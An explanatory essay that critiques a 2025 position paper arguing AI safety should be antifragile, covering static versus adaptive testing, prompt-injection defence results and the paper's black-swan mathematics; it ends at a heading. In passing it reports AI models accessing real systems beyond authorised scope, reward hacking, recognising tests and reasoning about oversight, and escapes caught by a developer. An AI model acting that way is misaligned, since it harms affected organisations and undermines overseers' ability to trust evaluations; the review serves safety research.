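# "AI Safety Must Embrace an Antifragile Perspective": the 2025 position paper by Ming Jin and Hyunin Lee

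## What do Jin and Lee say is wrong with testing an AI system once?

Companies usually test an AI system for safety before releasing it. They give a chatbot a set list of harmful requests and count the refusals, or alter a few pixels in a picture of a stop sign and check that an image classifier still recognises it. A fixed benchmark or one-time check like these is a static test. In *Position: AI Safety Must Embrace an Antifragile Perspective* (2025), Ming Jin of Virginia Tech and Hyunin Lee of UC Berkeley argue that passing such a test is weak evidence that a system is safe when its surroundings keep changing. They want AI systems, and the people who run them, to become safer through repeated, controlled exposure to shocks.

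Jin and Lee presented the paper at the International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML), one of the field's main conferences, in Vancouver in July 2025. A version on the preprint server arXiv is dated September 2025. Position papers argue for a view about what the field should do, unlike ordinary research papers, which report results. ICML asks reviewers of position papers to judge whether the case is clear, well supported and worth discussing, even if they disagree with it.

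Jin and Lee's thesis is that robustness should become "a dynamic, ever-evolving property". Each new stressor (anything that strains a system, such as an attack, a rare event or a change in its surroundings) should add to the system's capacity to adapt, so stress-testing and the search for new kinds of attack would continue after release. In the conference proceedings abstract, Jin and Lee want this capacity to expand "over repeated exposures", but in the arXiv abstract it expands "over time". The arXiv wording leaves out what is specific to antifragility, because time passes whether or not anything strains the system.

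### What "antifragile" means

Nassim Nicholas Taleb, an essayist and former trader, coined the word "antifragile" because he could find no true opposite of "fragile", and he made it the title of a 2012 book. A wine glass is fragile. A block of metal is robust because a knock that would break the glass leaves it unchanged. Jin and Lee's example of resilience is a rubber band, which stretches and then returns to its old shape. The immune system is antifragile, at least in its response to vaccines, because mild exposure to a pathogen better prepares the body for a serious one.

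Taleb also described antifragility mathematically. Within some range of stress, an antifragile thing has a convex response curve (one that bends upward), so it benefits more from varying stress than from steady stress with the same average. For example, if the benefit equals the square of the dose, a steady dose of 2 yields 4 each time, while doses that alternate between 1 and 3 yield 1 and 9, which average 5. Too much stress still does harm, as when a heavy enough load tears a muscle that exercise would otherwise build. Jin and Lee borrow the term and the intuition but give their own formal definition, which tracks whether errors shrink over time.

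In Jin and Lee's argument about AI, the thing that gets stronger is sometimes a model and sometimes the community of people who build and test it. There is a similar ambiguity in one of their examples from nature, bacteria that develop resistance to antibiotics. The population improves because the survivors multiply, but the bacteria that the drug kills gain nothing.

Jin and Lee want developers to keep ordinary safeguards. They say robustness protects against known or bounded disturbances, resilience lets a system recover from a near-failure, and antifragility builds on both. They accept that robustness may be enough where conditions are stable, but think antifragility matters more in open-ended settings such as language models and cybersecurity. They would run most stress tests in simulation or on a small scale. They answer the objection that developers already update their models by saying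 that such updates are reactive and that new weaknesses can appear faster than anyone patches them. A footnote adds that jailbreaks (prompts that get a model to break its safety rules) often emerge within days of a new guardrail, but Jin and Lee don't measure how fast weaknesses appear or how fast developers patch them.

### Three reasons to distrust a static test

Jin and Lee give three reasons why a static test misleads. First, the environment changes as attackers invent new methods, users behave differently and the climate shifts, while the tested system remains a fixed target. Second, developers' models of the world are incomplete, so even an unchanging world can surprise them, and a certificate of robustness may make them overconfident. Third, systems decay when nobody challenges them.

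Power grid operators, for example, have long paid testers to attack their networks. But they keep adding remote sensors, connected devices and renewable generation, so last year's test covered a somewhat different grid.

The language-model example is less apt. In it, a chatbot looks safe in early tests, and then users discover a prompt that gets past its guardrails. But if nobody retrained the model in between, the prompt would already have worked on the day of the test, so the test was too narrow from the start. This affects the remedy, because developers can widen a narrow test before release, but they have to keep repeating a test when conditions change after it.

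The narrowness of a test explains much of what it misses. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) tested 12 published defences against jailbreaks and prompt injections (instructions that an attacker plants in material the model will read). Most of the defences' designers had reported attack success near zero, but attackers who adapted to each defence succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of them. Two of the defences had let through as little as 1% of a benchmark's fixed attacks, but let through over 95% of the adaptive ones. The attack success rate rose because the attackers tried harder, not because the defences or the world had changed. The attackers also had generous computing budgets, so the figures show that the defences can fail, not how often ordinary users would defeat them.

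Work from 2026 finds the same gap. In *BrowseSafe++* (2026), a detector that screens web pages before an AI agent reads them blocked 94.53% of the original attack pages. But when attackers could make up to 64 attempts at each of 1,024 tasks, they succeeded on 84.18% with the detector in place, against 93.55% without it. *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (2026) reports a smaller gap. Averaged across defences on one small model, the best attack's success rate rose from 21.7% to 41.8% once attackers could adapt. In *Benchmarking Web Agent Defenses Against Adaptive Visual Prompt Injection* (2026), attackers compromised an agent behind one defence 15.9% of the time with fixed attacks and 80.6% with adaptive ones. The increases in that paper were largest where the fixed attacks had done worst. Part of the reason is that a rate of 90% has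 little room to rise, but developers act on the low rates because they are reassuring.

*Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (2026) reports a result that counts against Jin and Lee's argument. It tested nine defensive set-ups, each guarding secrets that the model held, against an adaptive attacker. Every defence that relied on the model to protect itself eventually broke, but a filter in ordinary program code, which checked each answer before the user saw it, leaked nothing in 15,000 attacks. Objections to static tests therefore don't automatically apply to static defences. The filter didn't need to learn from the attacks, probably because its designers knew in advance exactly what it had to block, which is true of few safety problems.

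### How fast does a test go stale?

Most use of AI is not hostile, and the best evidence about ordinary use comes from OpenAI. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) analysed about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from four releases between August 2025 and March 2026. They tested two ways of forecasting a new model's misbehaviour against what happened after release. One used "challenging prompts", real prompts that had drawn bad answers from earlier models. The other simulated deployment by sampling conversations with the previous model, cutting each one off after a user's message and having the new model write the next reply. Where the rate of some misbehaviour had changed by a factor of at least 1.5, forecasts from the challenging prompts got the direction right 54% of the time, barely better than chance, compared with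 92% for the simulation.

This counts against the usual static test, but it also complicates Jin and Lee's argument, because the simulation is itself a check that developers run before release, and it works by being representative. For GPT-5.4, however, the simulation did no better overall than simply assuming that the new model would misbehave exactly as often as the last one.

The same data give a rough idea of how fast the environment changes. Williams and colleagues separated errors caused by changes in users' conversations from errors caused by flaws in the simulation. With a perfect simulation, the largest remaining error for GPT-5.4 would have been a factor of about 2.5. Even with public conversations from 2023 and 2024, they could pick the better-behaved of two much newer models 63.9% of the time. Chat seems to change slowly enough for a good test to stay useful for a while. The researchers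 warn against extending this to models that gain new tools or abilities, which are the cases that worry Jin and Lee most.

### Blind spots and decay

The claim about incomplete models of the world has better support. (Jin and Lee go on to argue that "black swans", rare catastrophes that people had treated as practically impossible or far less harmful than they are, are inevitable.) Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' real systems during security tests. The test instructions described a simulation with no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the machines online. Anthropic first searched roughly 141,000 transcripts in which staff believed internet access had been possible. It missed the fourth case because that set left out some transcripts with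 access. A later search of about 481 million transcripts found nothing else as severe.

Those testers were wrong about their own test, and running it more times would probably have led to more break-ins. In a separate evaluation, the UK AI Security Institute deliberately turned on internet access. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), Claude Mythos 5 went beyond the scope of that exercise in 9 of 43 runs, in ways that affected real people and organisations.

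More simply, a test may be too small to catch rare failures. In an example from Williams and colleagues, a failure occurs once in 10 million conversations. A simulation of one million conversations would have about a one in ten chance of including it.

Decay is the weakest of the three reasons Jin and Lee give. They write that when a system no longer faces challenging new scenarios, its ability to generalise "can atrophy", as happens in nature. An idle muscle shrinks because the body breaks it down. But a trained model's weights, the numbers that make it up, stay the same after release unless someone trains it further, so a lack of new challenges cannot weaken it.

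Atrophy could also mean that the world changes while the model stays the same, so the model fits it less well. Jin and Lee describe it this way in an appendix, where they say systems degrade "if the environment drifts away from training conditions". Williams and colleagues found some evidence for this. The rate of a typical misbehaviour varied more during the life of one release than between one release and the next, although OpenAI was also changing the model's standing instructions in that period. But on this reading, atrophy is the same thing as the changing environment.

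Alternatively, developers may keep training a model on a narrow task until its other abilities suffer. This is a real danger, and Jin and Lee's remarks on over-optimisation point to it. But the extra training causes the damage, so it wouldn't happen to an idle model. Or perhaps the people decay, since a security team that meets no new attacks for a year loses practice and lets its list of threats go out of date. The comparison with muscles fits this case best, but Jin and Lee never develop it.

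### What the abstract promises

In the abstract, Jin and Lee list "scenario diversity, reward hacking, and over-alignment" as limitations of static testing that they will identify. They discuss scenario diversity mainly by warning that no single test suite covers open-ended adversaries. In the body of the paper, they mention reward hacking only twice, in passing. Reward hacking means earning a high score on whatever training rewards while missing the purpose behind it. For example, GPT-5.1 had a habit of using its browser tool as a calculator while behaving as if it had run a search, which Williams and colleagues call "calculator hacking". Over-alignment appears once, in brackets, as "over-alignment to a fixed environment", with no definition. It presumably means fitting a system so closely to its training conditions that it does badly elsewhere.

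By leaving this out, Jin and Lee miss a good argument, and a better one than the argument about atrophy. If training rewards whatever does well on a fixed test, scores can rise while safety stays the same.

Models can also tell tests from real use, a problem that Jin and Lee do not raise. When Williams and colleagues asked GPT-5.2 to classify records of its own behaviour, it labelled 98.9–100% of those from traditional tests as tests, compared with 5.38% of real conversations. The model saw each record in full and was asked directly, so this measures what it can detect when asked. But in the tests of alignment (whether a model pursues the aims its developers intend), it reasoned about how it was being overseen in 62–76% of samples, compared with 0.12% in real use. Even repeated testing could miss a model that behaves well only when it suspects a test.

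Jin and Lee cite one criticism of what safety tests measure. In 2024 Richard Ren and colleagues reported that many safety benchmarks correlate strongly with general ability, so a company could present a more capable model as a safer one, which they called "safetywashing". The criticism is fair, but it has little to do with benchmarks being static, since a test with new questions every month could correlate with general ability just as strongly.

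By 2026 the worry had shifted from what the benchmarks measure to whether training teaches models to beat them. The researcher Ajeya Cotra (2026) writes in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that companies publish results on various alignment benchmarks, but outsiders can hardly tell whether training taught the models to game them. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists among its limitations that models may recognise evaluations more often than the company believes. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed one section of that report for the evaluation group METR in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. They describe their review as a relatively lightweight exercise that relied on the report alone. Their best guess agreed with Anthropic's conclusion that the risk of catastrophe from misaligned models was low. They based this mainly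 on the models' still limited abilities, and they were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk.

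## Does the paper prove that catastrophic surprises are inevitable?

The paper doesn't prove that catastrophic surprises are inevitable, although Jin and Lee say it does. They show that developers who badly overrate a policy (a rule for choosing an action in each situation) can do much worse than they could have done. They don't prove that developers will make that mistake. The best evidence that they will is that researchers keep finding kinds of attack that few people had expected.

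Most of the theorems come from earlier work by a larger group that included both of them. Lee, Abel and colleagues (2024) argued in *A Black Swan Hypothesis in Markov Decision Process via Irrationality* that disasters can surprise people even when the world hasn't changed, because people had misjudged their likelihood or harm. One of their examples is Victor Prather, who rode a balloon to 113,720 feet in 1961 to test a space suit. The suit worked, but the planners had treated its faceplate as a minor detail. During the sea landing, Prather opened the faceplate to breathe fresh air, slipped into the water while attaching himself to a rescue line, and drowned when the suit filled.

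### The true environment and the perceived model

Jin and Lee use a Markov decision process, a standard mathematical model of sequential decisions. At each step the world is in one of several states, and a person or program chooses an action. The state and action determine a reward (a number, negative for losses) and the odds of each next state. The model is called "Markov" because those odds depend only on the present state and action, not on anything earlier. For a delivery robot, the state could be its location and battery level, and the actions could be driving on or recharging. The value of a policy, written V, is the total reward it earns on average, though later rewards may count for less.

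The argument uses two of these processes, the true environment, M, and the perceived model, M†, which is the world as developers or the system believe it to be. Both have the same states and actions, but their rewards and probabilities may differ. A function u turns each true reward into a perceived one, and a function w does the same for probabilities.

The idea behind u and w comes from cumulative prospect theory, Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman's 1992 model of how people choose between risky options. Small losses feel bigger than they are, but the feeling levels off as losses grow, so a ruinous loss can seem merely bad. Unlikely losses seem even less likely than they are, and some seem impossible.

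That last part reverses a finding of prospect theory. In the theory, people typically give too much weight to a small chance of a severe loss, which helps explain why they buy insurance. But Jin and Lee cite Kahneman and Tversky for people "often underestimating the likelihood of rare events". People do sometimes dismiss a real danger, as Prather's planners did, so the model can still describe some disasters. However, prospect theory is no reason to think that people always make this mistake.

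### What counts as a black swan?

The argument turns on what Jin and Lee call the robustness gap:

Δ(t) = V_M(π*) − V_M(π†)

Here π* is the policy that is actually best, and π† is the policy that looks best in the perceived model at time t. Both values are measured in the true environment, so the gap between them is the value lost by trusting a mistaken model. By Jin and Lee's definition, a black swan occurs whenever this gap is large, but they don't say how large it must be.

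The paper's definition of a "black swan" includes events that aren't catastrophes. Suppose a hospital could gain 1,000 from a new diagnostic tool, but its managers wrongly think the tool is useless and keep an old one worth 100. The hospital gets 900 less than it could have, which counts as a black swan even though it has only missed a benefit. The paper later describes a system that runs into severe losses it had expected to be mild, but the definition doesn't require this.

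The definition can also leave out real black swans, because V is an average. A one-in-a-million chance of losing a million adds only 1 to the gap, half as much as a certain loss of 2.

According to *The black swan paradox* (2025), Taleb calls an event a black swan if it is rare and unpredictable, has an extreme impact, and looks wholly predictable afterwards. Lee and colleagues stayed closer to these criteria than the position paper does. They defined a black swan as a particular action in a particular state, where the true loss exceeds the perceived loss by more than a set amount and the true probability is tiny but above zero, while people treat it as zero. If the position paper had kept that definition, the hospital's missed benefit wouldn't qualify.

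### Some environments, or all of them?

In Theorem 3.2, Jin and Lee state that no black swan can occur if the environment has only two states or lasts only one step. In Theorem 3.3, they state that for any environment with at least three states and two steps, one can construct a perceived model whose best policy is catastrophically bad in the true environment. They conclude that black swans are inevitable wherever severe, unlikely losses are possible.

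The original results are more modest. Lee and colleagues proved that distortion leaves the best policy unchanged in certain one-step and two-state problems (Theorems 1 and 2), and that it changes the best policy in at least one environment with three states and two steps (Theorem 3).

A third state matters because it makes people weigh how likely a loss is against how bad it is. If a choice can only end well or badly, the best action is the one with the higher chance of ending well, and people still choose it if distortion keeps the chances in the same order. With three possible outcomes, suppose one action leads to a certain loss of 10, and another has a 1% chance of losing 10,000 and otherwise loses nothing. The second action loses 100 on average, but someone who treats 1% as zero expects it to lose nothing, so they choose it and lose 90 more on average than they had to.

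The restatement changes "some environment" to "any environment", which makes it false. In an environment where every reward is zero, every policy has a value of zero, so no misperception can create a gap in value.

Excluding such empty cases would still leave a deeper problem with what counts as a misperception. If developers may be wrong in any way at all, they can mistake the worst action for the best one even in a single step, which contradicts Theorem 3.2. Limiting their errors to those that u and w allow makes many ordinary environments immune. One example is a maze in which every move has a guaranteed result and the only reward comes at the last step. Because w does not distort certainties, the best route still looks best as long as u keeps bigger prizes looking bigger, however many states the maze has.

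Even if we grant the theorem, it is only about misperceptions that somebody could construct. Similarly, one could draw a map of almost any riverside city that sends drivers into the water, but whether drivers end up there depends on the maps they use. Jin and Lee add that a black swan "thereby occurs with non-zero probability", but they never say how likely developers are to hold one perceived model rather than another, so we can't work out that probability.

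### A black swan with two states

Theorem 3.2 is false too, though the error doesn't weaken the paper's argument. For example, a company has an old machine that it will need for two more months. It can repair the machine for 10 a month, or replace it today for 100 and pay nothing afterwards. This problem has two states (old machine and new machine), two steps and no uncertainty. Keeping the old machine costs 20 in total, so the company should keep it.

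Now suppose the managers perceive losses through the function u(x) = −2 ln(1 − x), where x is the true reward and is negative for a loss. This function has the shape Jin and Lee require: small losses feel larger than they are, and the curve flattens as losses grow. A loss of 10 feels like −4.80, and two such losses feel like −9.59. A single loss of 100 feels like only −9.23, so the managers replace the machine and lose 100 instead of 20. The robustness gap is 80 in an environment where it should be zero.

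What went wrong? In their proof for two states, Lee and colleagues assume that no reward arrives before the last step, so nobody ever has to add up losses from different times. The restatement drops that assumption. (The proof points back to it with a broken cross-reference, which may be how it got lost.)

The one-step claim also needs correcting. The definition of u allows the curve to go flat, so that a loss of 5 and a loss of 5,000 feel the same. Someone who sees the world that way might pick either, so a single step is enough for a disaster. Harmful misperception can arise in simpler settings than Jin and Lee thought, which makes it more common and, if anything, helps their case.

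### A sound result that assumes the mistake

Corollary 3.4 is the soundest part of the mathematics. It concerns the truly best policy and the policy that developers choose because it looks best to them. Suppose the two policies have the following values.

| | True value | Perceived value |
|---|---|---|
| Truly best policy | 100 | 99 |
| Chosen policy | 91 | 101 |

The developers misjudge the best policy by 1 and the policy they choose by 10, and they believe the chosen policy is better by 2. Jin and Lee prove that the actual gap between the two policies must be at least the larger error minus the other two numbers, or 10 − (2 + 1) = 7. The actual gap is 100 − 91 = 9, which satisfies this bound.

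Because of the 10, the corollary applies only if developers have badly misjudged the policy they choose, which an argument for inevitability has to establish. Jin and Lee say that Theorem 3.3 justifies this assumption, but the theorem is only about misperceptions that one could construct.

Jin and Lee also use the corollary to recommend bringing the perceived model closer to the true environment so that the gap shrinks. The corollary gives only a minimum for the gap, and lowering that minimum doesn't guarantee a smaller gap. But the advice is right, and a different inequality supports it. The chosen policy looks at least as good as the truly best one, so it can be worse in reality only because of errors in judging the two. The gap therefore can't exceed the sum of those errors, which is 11 in the example. If developers judged both policies to within 1, they could lose at most 2.

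In a footnote, Jin and Lee try to show that the large error must exist. They say that it has a positive minimum, proportional to the smallest probability of a black swan times the amount by which people understate the loss. They credit this to "Theorem 5.1" of the earlier paper. The result is in fact Theorem 4 there, and Lee and colleagues give a longer formula that holds only "under specific conditions":

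((R_max − R_bs) ε_min − R_bs ε_bs) × (R_max − R_bs) × C_bs / R_max²

R_max is the largest possible loss. R_bs is the size of loss beyond which people understate losses by more than C_bs. The two ε terms are the smallest probability of a black swan and an upper limit on that probability. The formula gives the minimum up to a constant factor.

With a largest loss (R_max) of 100, an understatement of 10, and probabilities of 0.5% and 1%, the formula gives 0.016 if people start to understate losses by that much at 20 (R_bs). If they start at 60, it gives −0.016, which guarantees nothing because the size of an error can't be negative. The simplified version in the footnote gives 0.05 in both cases. The original formula can be positive only if R_bs is less than half of R_max, so it guarantees nothing when people judge ordinary losses well and misjudge only the most extreme ones, which is how most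 of us would picture a black swan.

### Does time make disaster certain?

Jin and Lee mention only briefly a simpler argument for inevitability, that the impact of once-in-a-decade black swans is "almost guaranteed over long horizons". If an event has a 10% chance of happening each year, independently of other years, the chance that it happens at least once is 65% over ten years and 96% over thirty.

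Lee and colleagues try to turn this into a formula for how many steps pass before a black swan becomes likely. In their proof, they divide an inequality by a negative number and fail to reverse it. The basic idea is still correct, because if the chance per step stays above some fixed positive level, the event will eventually happen.

But antifragility is meant to reduce that chance over time. Whether the event is still inevitable depends on how fast people learn, which a theorem about misperception can't establish. If people learn enough to halve the 10% every year, the chance that the event ever happens stays below 20%. Slower learning may not be enough. If the risk is 10% in the first year, 5% in the second, 3.3% in the third and so on, the event is still certain to happen eventually, but it would take roughly 500 years to reach even odds, so that certainty would matter little to anyone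 alive today.

### What disagreement among experts shows

If the mathematics doesn't prove that catastrophic surprises are inevitable, the claim needs evidence about real developers. Jin and Lee start with the disagreement among AI researchers about extreme risks. Some want to halt or heavily restrict advanced AI, while others see it as a tool that poses little existential threat. Since these views can't all be right, Jin and Lee infer that part of the field is misjudging the dangers, and that the robustness gap is therefore permanent.

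A wrong belief about risk doesn't always lead to a bad policy. If one engineer puts the risk of a disaster at 1% and a colleague puts it at 20%, at least one of them is surely wrong, but both may insist on the same tests before release.

It also matters who is wrong. If the mistaken people have no say over what a company releases, their mistake doesn't affect its policy. If they do have a say and are too cautious, the public misses out on something useful, which is a loss but hardly a catastrophe. The loose definition of a black swan doesn't distinguish between these cases.

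Jin and Lee write that no consensus on the "true reward" emerges. Some of this disagreement may be about what people want rather than about facts. If so, there may be no single true reward. The robustness gap is a difference in true reward, so it would then have no single value either.

### The record of new attacks

The history of attacks on AI systems is better evidence. Jin and Lee begin with the discovery, which they date to 2014 and call a revelation for the whole field, that tiny changes to an image can make a classifier mislabel it. Researchers then showed that such attacks also work in the physical world, for example on printed and photographed images. Others showed that an attacker who tampers with a model's training can plant a backdoor, a hidden trigger that makes the model misbehave. Jin and Lee say people thought each of these attacks "unlikely" or "impractical" until papers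 demonstrated how easy it was. Their argument would be stronger if they had quoted someone who thought so at the time.

Still, the inductive argument is reasonable. The field has been surprised many times, so its current list of dangers is probably incomplete. Anthropic's cybersecurity tests that were accidentally connected to the internet fit this pattern. In the paper's model, the testers had assigned a probability of about zero to a real transition.

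The record is weaker evidence for catastrophe than for surprise. When a researcher fools an image classifier in a laboratory, nobody gets hurt, and the harm the same trick does elsewhere depends on what the classifier controls. New attacks could also keep appearing while each does less damage than the last, and a list of discoveries wouldn't reveal that. The pattern also doesn't hold for every system, since the program-code filter withstood every attack in its test. But most developers of general-purpose models aren't working on a task as narrow as that filter's, so they should expect more surprises and plan for the possibility that one of them is catastrophic.

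## How would one tell whether a system is antifragile?

Under Jin and Lee's test, a system is antifragile if its average shortfall from the best it could have done decreases over time. A system can pass without experiencing a shock, and it can also pass while getting worse. Two earlier definitions refer to shocks or changing conditions, but they have other problems.

### Two loops

Jin and Lee describe the people who build and run AI as working in two loops. In the fast loop, they improve a policy while assuming their current perceived model is right. In the slow loop, they revise that model when it proves wrong. For example, a company might spend a month in the fast loop, training a chatbot to resist every kind of attack on its list. When users discover a new kind, the company adds it to the list, which is the slow loop.

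To score a policy, they choose a comparator, the model of the world in which they judge it. The gap is how far the policy falls short of the best one in that world. They average the gap over all the policies tried in one round of the fast loop, which gives a single number, Δ(t), for each period t of the slow loop. Then they average those numbers over all the periods so far:

R(T) = (Δ(1) + Δ(2) + … + Δ(T)) / T

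This is the dynamic regret. In machine learning, "regret" usually means a shortfall against a better choice, and it is "dynamic" when that choice may change from one period to the next. Under Definition 4.1, a system is antifragile if R(T) falls as T grows, apart from random fluctuations, and fragile if R(T) rises.

The averaging inside the fast loop can penalize a team for policies it never releases, because Jin and Lee include stress-test versions in the average. Suppose a team tries three drafts with gaps of 30, 6 and 0, and releases only the last. Its score for the period is 12, although the policy users received had a gap of 0. A more cautious team that tries three drafts with gaps of 8 and releases one of them gets a better score of 8. Counting only released policies would fix this.

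Jin and Lee also want the fast loop to converge on a good policy, but their condition for this is too weak. It only requires the average gap to become small relative to N, the number of policies tried. A gap that stays at 10 meets the condition, because 10 is small relative to a large enough N.

A system whose regret stays level would be robust. Jin and Lee say we "seldom observe" such a system, because threats and bad adaptations accumulate until it either improves or decays. They offer no data for this. The program-code filter that leaked nothing in 15,000 attacks looks like a counterexample. Measured by leaks, its gap was zero throughout that test and could not fall, so a perfect record wouldn't count as antifragile.

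### Improvement without shocks

Definition 4.1 does not mention stressors. If a team spends a year fixing bugs it already knew about, its system's regret will fall. The system then counts as antifragile, even if nothing strained it and the work would ordinarily be called maintenance.

Jin and Lee come close to including stressors in their definition. Just before it, they introduce V(T), which limits how much the comparator can change over time. V(T) could have served as a rough measure of strain, but they don't use it in the definition. In an appendix, they write that antifragile systems should treat unexpected events as lessons, and perhaps seek out stressors, but a system can meet the definition without doing either.

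### What an average hides

A running average falls whenever the newest gap is smaller than the average so far, even if the gap itself is growing. Here are three invented systems:

| System | Gap in each period | Average so far |
|---|---|---|
| A | 10, 2, 3, 4 | 10, 6, 5, 4.75 |
| B | 1, 9, 8, 7 | 1, 5, 6, 6.25 |
| C | 10, 8, 6, 4, 2, 60 | 10, 9, 8, 7, 6, 15 |

System A has been getting worse since the second period, but its average gap keeps falling because the first period was so bad. The average would start to rise only if a new gap exceeded 4.75.

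System B has the opposite problem. After a calm first period, a shock hits it in the second, and it does a little better in each period after that. A system that learns from a shock should behave roughly this way, but System B counts as fragile because its average rises each time.

System C looks antifragile for five periods and then suffers a disaster. Taleb tells a similar story about a turkey that a farmer feeds every day. Each meal makes the turkey more confident that the farmer means well, so its confidence is highest just before he kills it.

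A disaster also makes the test easier to pass afterwards. If System C returns to gaps of 2, its average falls from 15 to 13.1 and then to 11.75, so it counts as antifragile again whether or not anyone has learned from the disaster.

### Taleb's curve

The older definition, from Taleb and Douady's *Mathematical Definition, Mapping, and Detection of (Anti)Fragility* (2012), is based on how a payoff changes when the thing it depends on becomes more volatile. In one example, a government expects unemployment of 9% and forecasts a deficit of 200 billion. At 8% the deficit would be 75 billion, and at 10% it would be 550 billion. If 8% and 10% are equally likely, the average deficit is 312.5 billion, which is 112.5 billion worse than the forecast. The budget is fragile because one extra point of unemployment adds 350 billion to the deficit, while one point less reduces it by only 125 billion.

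An antifragile payoff is convex, so the reverse is true. Taleb (2012), in *On the Difference Between a Large Stone and a Thousand Pebbles*, gives the example that lifting 100 pounds once builds more strength than lifting 50 pounds twice. Taleb and West (2023), in *Working with Convex Responses*, apply the idea to cancer drugs. If the response is convex, a dose at 120% of the standard followed by one at 80% should work better than two standard doses.

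A system with a convex response might gain from most shocks and still be ruined by one, so Taleb and Douady also require a limit on losses. They conclude that no single number can measure antifragility. *Beyond Resilience* (2026), a paper on the cybersecurity of critical infrastructure, measures antifragility by a convex response to limited stress and also treats convexity alone as insufficient.

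This approach can detect fragility without waiting for a disaster. Suppose a bank has tested itself against a 15% fall in the stock market. Taleb and Douady would have it repeat the test for falls of 10% and 20%. If going from 15% to 20% adds more to the bank's losses than going from 15% to 10% removes, the bank probably has hidden risks in more extreme conditions. They mention Dexia, a bank that got into financial distress days after passing a stress test. AI developers could similarly vary the number of attempts they allow an attacker. But this only shows how a system responds to more or less of a known stressor, so it would miss a new kind of attack.

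Jin and Lee object that this definition describes a fixed payoff, while AI systems and the people who run them learn and adapt. The objection is fair, because a response curve shows how a system copes with stress at one moment, and they want to know whether it will cope better later.

### Regret that grows more slowly than change

Jin (2024), in *Preparing for Black Swans*, had already tried to combine learning with Taleb's curve. Jin calls a system antifragile if its total dynamic regret is a strictly concave function of how much its environment varies, meaning that each extra unit of variability adds less regret than the one before. The curve bends the opposite way from Taleb's because regret is something to minimize. Jin also requires regret to stay between zero and the variability itself.

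Suppose regret is √V, where V is the variability. (This satisfies the last requirement when V is zero or at least 1.) If V alternates between 0 and 100, regret alternates between 0 and 10 and averages 5. If V stays at 50, regret stays at about 7.07. So the system does better on average when variability alternates between zero and high than when it is always moderate.

But more variability still means more regret, and this system does best when nothing changes. The same is true of any system that meets Jin's definition, provided variability can grow without limit. The regret curve must keep rising, because a strictly concave curve that starts to fall will fall faster and faster and eventually drop below zero, which the definition does not allow.

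Regret per unit of variability does improve as variability increases. If regret grows with √V, four times as much change brings only twice as much regret. That is useful, but the system is limiting the damage from change, which is closer to robustness than to gaining from shocks.

### What no method can guarantee

Besbes, Gur and Zeevi (2013), in *Non-stationary Stochastic Optimization*, studied a decision-maker whose costs keep changing, with a limit, V, on the total amount of change over T steps. They proved that no method can guarantee that average regret per step will approach zero if V grows in proportion to T, though some methods can if V grows more slowly than T.

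In one standard case, the best total regret that any method can guarantee grows like V^(1/3) × T^(2/3). Ignoring constant factors, if V is 1, total regret is 100 over 1,000 steps, or 0.1 per step, and 10,000 over a million steps, or 0.01 per step. But if V equals T, total regret also equals T, so the average stays at 1 per step however long the decision-maker learns.

The proof of a similar result in *Learning to Optimize under Non-Stationarity* (2018) shows why. It divides time into blocks, each with a new problem. What the learner worked out in one block doesn't help in the next, so it has to learn all over again.

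The formula does not satisfy the 2024 definition, even though it is concave in V for a fixed T. Jin explains that the definition covers environments that never settle down, where V grows in proportion to T. In those environments, the guaranteed regret grows linearly with T.

Jin replies that real environments have structure that a learner can exploit. For example, a power grid might switch between a few hidden conditions. A learner that learns to recognise them could do well however often the grid switches, because it wouldn't have to start again each time. Other environments change smoothly or give some warning. Besbes and colleagues also suggest that most real settings are much less harsh than one that can respond to every decision in the worst possible way.

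This is plausible for power grids and ordinary users, but less so for attackers, who respond to each new defence. Jin also admits that methods built for a fixed set of hidden conditions fall short when new ones appear, and that assuming smooth or predictable change may exclude surprises from the start. This is a large concession in a paper about black swans, because the structure that makes learning possible may be missing when one arrives.

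Jin and Lee accept that avoiding every black swan is unrealistic, and their definition requires only that regret fall, not that it approach zero. A system whose average regret fell slowly from 100 towards 99 would meet it.

### Compared with what?

Whether a system counts as antifragile also depends on the comparator used to measure its regret. The natural comparator is the best possible policy in the true environment, but developers couldn't observe regret measured that way. They would need to know how well that policy would do in the real world, including in disasters that haven't happened yet, and if they knew all that, they could use the policy itself.

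Jin and Lee therefore allow a second choice, the best model that people can feasibly build. Developers can at least estimate regret against that model, but their estimate leaves out any danger that nobody has thought of. Suppose a chatbot has a loss of 8 from known attacks, and the best policy would have a loss of 5. An unknown attack will add 50 to the chatbot's loss, which the best policy would avoid. The developers measure a gap of 3, but the true gap is 53.

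If researchers then discover the attack and add it to the comparator, the measured gap jumps from 3 to 53. The system looks fragile just when its operators have learned something important. If they had stopped looking for new attacks, the gap would have stayed small until somebody used this attack.

A system can also appear to improve only because the comparator changed. If conditions worsen so that the best possible policy is worth 80 instead of 100, and the system is still worth 70, the gap shrinks from 30 to 10 even though the system is no better than before.

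Jin and Lee admit that antifragility is "tricky to measure in practice". They suggest testing extreme scenarios in detailed simulations, using partial or counterfactual feedback (such as evidence of what would have happened under a different policy), and estimating statistically how uncertain the gap is. These methods would help with dangers people can already describe. For example, if a system passes 3,000 independent tests without a failure, its developers can be about 95% confident that it fails less than once in 1,000 tries, but only in situations like those tested. Simulations have the same limit, because their builders can only include what they know or can imagine.

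None of these suggestions would show whether shocks caused the improvement. Controlled experiments at different levels of stress would be better for that. Jin's 2024 paper recommends them and warns that watching a system go through one series of events isn't enough. Developers could train two copies of a system for the same length of time, expose only one to attacks, and try the same unfamiliar attacks on both. If the sheltered copy loses 8 and the stressed copy loses 5, the stress probably helped. Repeating the experiment with harsher attacks would show where stress begins to do harm.

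Even with a good test, researchers would still have to work out how to build a system that passes it. Jin and Lee call designing antifragile methods an "open problem" because catastrophes are too rare to provide much feedback, the environment may change abruptly, and attackers may adapt faster than the slow loop can respond.

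## What should developers do differently, and would it make AI safer?

Jin and Lee want developers to keep attacking their own systems after release and to tell one another what they find. By late 2026 OpenAI was doing much of this. It caught an escape in September within minutes, but the repairs it made after an escape in July had not prevented the September one.

### Four warning signs and nine strategies

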